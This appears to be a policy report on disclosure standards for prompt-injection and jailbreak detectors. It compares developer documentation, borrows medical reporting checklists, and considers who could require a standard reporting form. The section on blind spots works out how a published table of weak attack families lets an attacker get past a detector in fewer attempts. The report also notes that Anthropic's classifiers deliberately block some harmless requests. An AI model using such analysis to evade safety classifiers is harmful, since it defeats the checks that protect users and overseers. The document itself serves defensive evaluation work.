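The most serious gap is the detection limit, which is blank. Chen and colleagues did not include Prompt Guard 2 in their results on diluted attacks. But the detector caught only 46.8% of direct injections with no host text, so even without a curve we know it has no LOD95 for them at that threshold.

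### What developers publish now

The next table compares Meta's card with Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and with garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. Garak is an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, and its detectors check the models' responses for signs of failure.

| Field | Meta | Anthropic | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | Yes | Detailed scope, no classifier version | What each detector looks for |
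| Threshold and blanks | A target rate but no threshold | No | No |
| False-positive rate by kind of text | No | No | One overall rate, in another form |
| Blind-spot table | General warnings | List of topics out of scope | No |
| Threat model | General warnings | Draft severity scale | No |
| Expiry date | No | Warning that the classifiers may change | Date of evaluation only |
| The other four fields | No | No | No |

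Anthropic has the best entry for scope. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and gives examples of each. It also lists related topics that its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover, such as game cheating and online fraud.

Anthropic also says that it blocks many harmless requests on purpose. It applies a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. But it doesn't say how large, so a security team can't tell from this account whether the classifiers block 1% or 30% of its legitimate work. Anthropic can measure such rates, since it has published the share of production traffic that another of its classifier systems refused.

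Meta also reports a result that some customers may find more useful than a detection rate. On AgentDojo, the 86M model's score for preventing attacks was 81.2% at a 3% loss in the agent's usefulness. That loss measures how much work the agent fails to do because of false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports a similar measure, the share of tasks with at least one flagged harmless output. For the same model, this share was 2.1%, even though the model flagged only 0.6% of the outputs.

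Garak's developers are the most careful about sampling error. They calculate a 95% interval for each detector by resampling its results 10,000 times, and omit the interval if there are fewer than 50 samples. Their ranking is less useful. It uses F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so F1 does too. Take a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless texts:

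| Share of attacks in the test set | Precision | F1 | garak's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 | Excellent |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.26 | Poor |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.004 | Critical |

The detector is the same in every row. A detector that flagged every text in a balanced set would have an F1 of 0.67, which garak rates as good. Similarly, the detector in the documentation's sample file has an F1 of 0.85, rated excellent, but it correctly passes only 75% of the harmless responses and flags the rest. Users need that pass rate, which the file includes but the ranking doesn't use.

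Third parties have begun to publish their own tables. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, has columns for the threshold, the test software and whether the detector may have trained on the test data. It reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 3.2% of NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. The page does not give the model's size or the dataset revision, so the figure could not go into the specimen. *Confidently Wrong* found that the larger model flagged 19.2% of NotInject and the smaller one 13.0%, at much lower thresholds.

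*Gate AI Prompt Injection Benchmark* is probably the most thorough vendor document. The developers ran ten checks on their detector, most with a numerical pass mark, including whether a threshold transfers between datasets. Before comparing the detector with a competitor's, they reset its threshold to match the competitor's false-positive rate, which they could do only because the competitor had published that rate.

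### STARD and other precedents

Medicine faced a similar problem with diagnostic tests, whose published accuracy often came without the details needed to judge it. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies of such tests. Its 2015 edition has 30 items, and several correspond closely to fields in the form:

| STARD item | Counterpart for a detector |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | Scope |
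| Cut-offs, and whether researchers chose them in advance | Threshold |
| Handling of indeterminate results | Rule for unreadable verdicts |
| Severity of disease among the patients | Payload shares tested |
| Other conditions among people without the disease | Kinds of harmless text |
| Counts of correct and incorrect results | Counts in every table |

STARD has no field for an adversary because a disease does not change its symptoms in response to a published study. It also needs no expiry date because it applies to a single study, whereas a detector stays in service as software and attacks change. STARD sets no minimum standard, so researchers can report every item and still have a poor test. The form is stricter because an entry can be unacceptable.

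Two STARD items would improve the form. Researchers have to say who paid for the study and where they registered it. Registration makes it harder to drop a bad result, and a detector's developer could likewise register the list of text types and attack families before testing.

The checklist has already been extended to cover text. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, cites STARD-AI, a version for diagnostic studies that use AI, along with separate guidelines for studies of language models and of chatbots that give health advice. The medical study with the checklist mentioned above adapted STARD-AI's principles to assess a language model acting as a judge, which it treated as the "index test" (the test under assessment). An independent judge and blinded clinicians supplied the reference verdicts.

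A brief search did not turn up any metrology-based form for jailbreak or injection detectors, but parts of the idea exist:

- *Reduction of detection limit and quantification uncertainty due to interferent* (2022) argues that a detection limit is a better measure than accuracy for classifiers that separate a substance's signals from interfering ones in counting experiments. The most accurate setting did not give the lowest limit.
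- *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a general assessment catalogue, tells developers to record how they measure the failures of a detection method and how many they will accept.
- SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a commercial test plan for AI security products, covers direct, indirect and multimodal prompt injection. It appears on the website of AMTSO, a standards body for anti-malware tests.
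- Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting false-positive rates on realistic traffic and detection rates for each family, which would fill two of the ten fields.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Anthropic's margin for Fable 5, for example, blocks some harmless requests. A developer that knew more precisely what its classifier misses might be able to block fewer of them.

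### Should developers publish blind spots?

Both customers and attackers can use a blind-spot table to see where a detector is weak. How much it helps an attacker depends on the detector. In Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK on Llama-3, an attacker who picked one of the twelve families at random each time would get past the detector on about 26% of attempts, or roughly one in four. With the table, nearly every attempt would work, saving the attacker about three attempts.

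Now suppose a detector catches 99.9% of attacks in eleven families and half of those in the twelfth. An attacker who picks families at random would need about 23 attempts on average to succeed, compared with two for an attacker who has the table. Secrecy therefore helps a strong detector more, particularly if its operator bans accounts after a few flagged attempts. It helps very little if anyone can download the detector, because attackers can test it in private as often as they like.

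Heimann and colleagues published their attacks on contract review without first giving the detectors' makers time to respond. They reasoned that the weakness did not belong to any one product, that no patch could fix it within the usual waiting period, and that both the detectors and the attack wording were already public. The last reason is the strongest. The lack of a patch can also be a reason to wait, because customers stay exposed for longer after publication.

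Anthropic endorses the view that responsible publication of ordinary software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But under its severity scale, publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe. The two positions are compatible if researchers report a jailbreak privately and publish it later.

Complete secrecy has a cost that is easy to overlook. A buyer who sees only headline rates can't tell a detector with one large hole from a detector with many small ones, and a regulator can't tell whether a developer knew about the hole. Publishing different details to different readers is a reasonable compromise:

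| Tier | Readers | Contents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Scope, threshold, false-positive rates, detection limits, rates for broad groups of attacks, expiry date | Broad groups can hide a blind spot |
| Restricted | Auditors, regulators, and customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Full blind-spot table, recovery tests, effort tests | Small buyers and independent researchers still cannot compare products |
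| Sealed | An independent custodian | Test texts, labels and the score for each text | Outsiders cannot check the labels |

The objection to the public tier is serious, because MTK's results for two families in the same broad group were almost opposite. A developer could address it by publishing the lowest detection rate in each group without naming the family. Buyers would then know that the group contains a blind spot, but attackers would still have to find out which family it is.

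The auditor could publish a short conclusion for the restricted tier, such as whether any family with at least 59 independent tests fell below a stated detection rate. This would help small buyers somewhat, but not much if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Confidential tables can also leak.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish every test item, each model's response and its score, rather than seal test samples, because averages hide faulty items and tests that measure the wrong thing. The paper comes with a public archive of more than 10 million responses, built to show that this is feasible. It makes an exception where release would be illegal or unethical, which might cover working jailbreaks.

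The usual objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data. The detector PIGuard, whose training set contained 1,116 inputs from the BIPIA benchmark, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's held-out injections at a 1% false-positive rate but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. The held-out attacks were not in the training set, so even training on texts that closely resemble the test can inflate the result.

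Sealing the samples temporarily would partly address both arguments. The custodian could release them when the developer retires that version of the detector, after removing any that still work against current models. In the meantime, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files so anyone could later confirm nobody had changed them.

### Who could require the form

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the AI Act's code of practice also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models and its safeguards. A completed form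 would fit into this report, and the form's restricted tier would be well suited to it because the full report need not be public.

The code is voluntary, however, and Meta declined to sign it when it came out in 2025. A small downloadable detector such as Prompt Guard 2 is also unlikely to count as a general-purpose model by itself. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to work with metrology bodies to encourage the development of measurement methods. That work would be a natural way to introduce detection limits into European practice, though most chatbot filters are probably not high-risk systems by themselves.

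In the United States, the natural author of a standard form is NIST, where Currie worked. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the agency's AI centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment. Part of the centre's job is to help industry develop voluntary standards, so it could not force anyone to use the form. But if NIST published an annex on detectors, contracts and auditors could cite it.

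Outside auditors may be the quickest route to disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). These commitments are voluntary too, and the standards may not mention detectors. An auditor could still request the ten entries as evidence that a company's safeguards work, and could see the restricted tier.

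A large customer buying a detector, such as a bank or hospital, can already make the completed form a condition of the contract. It can also check the false-positive entry by running the detector on its own harmless documents.
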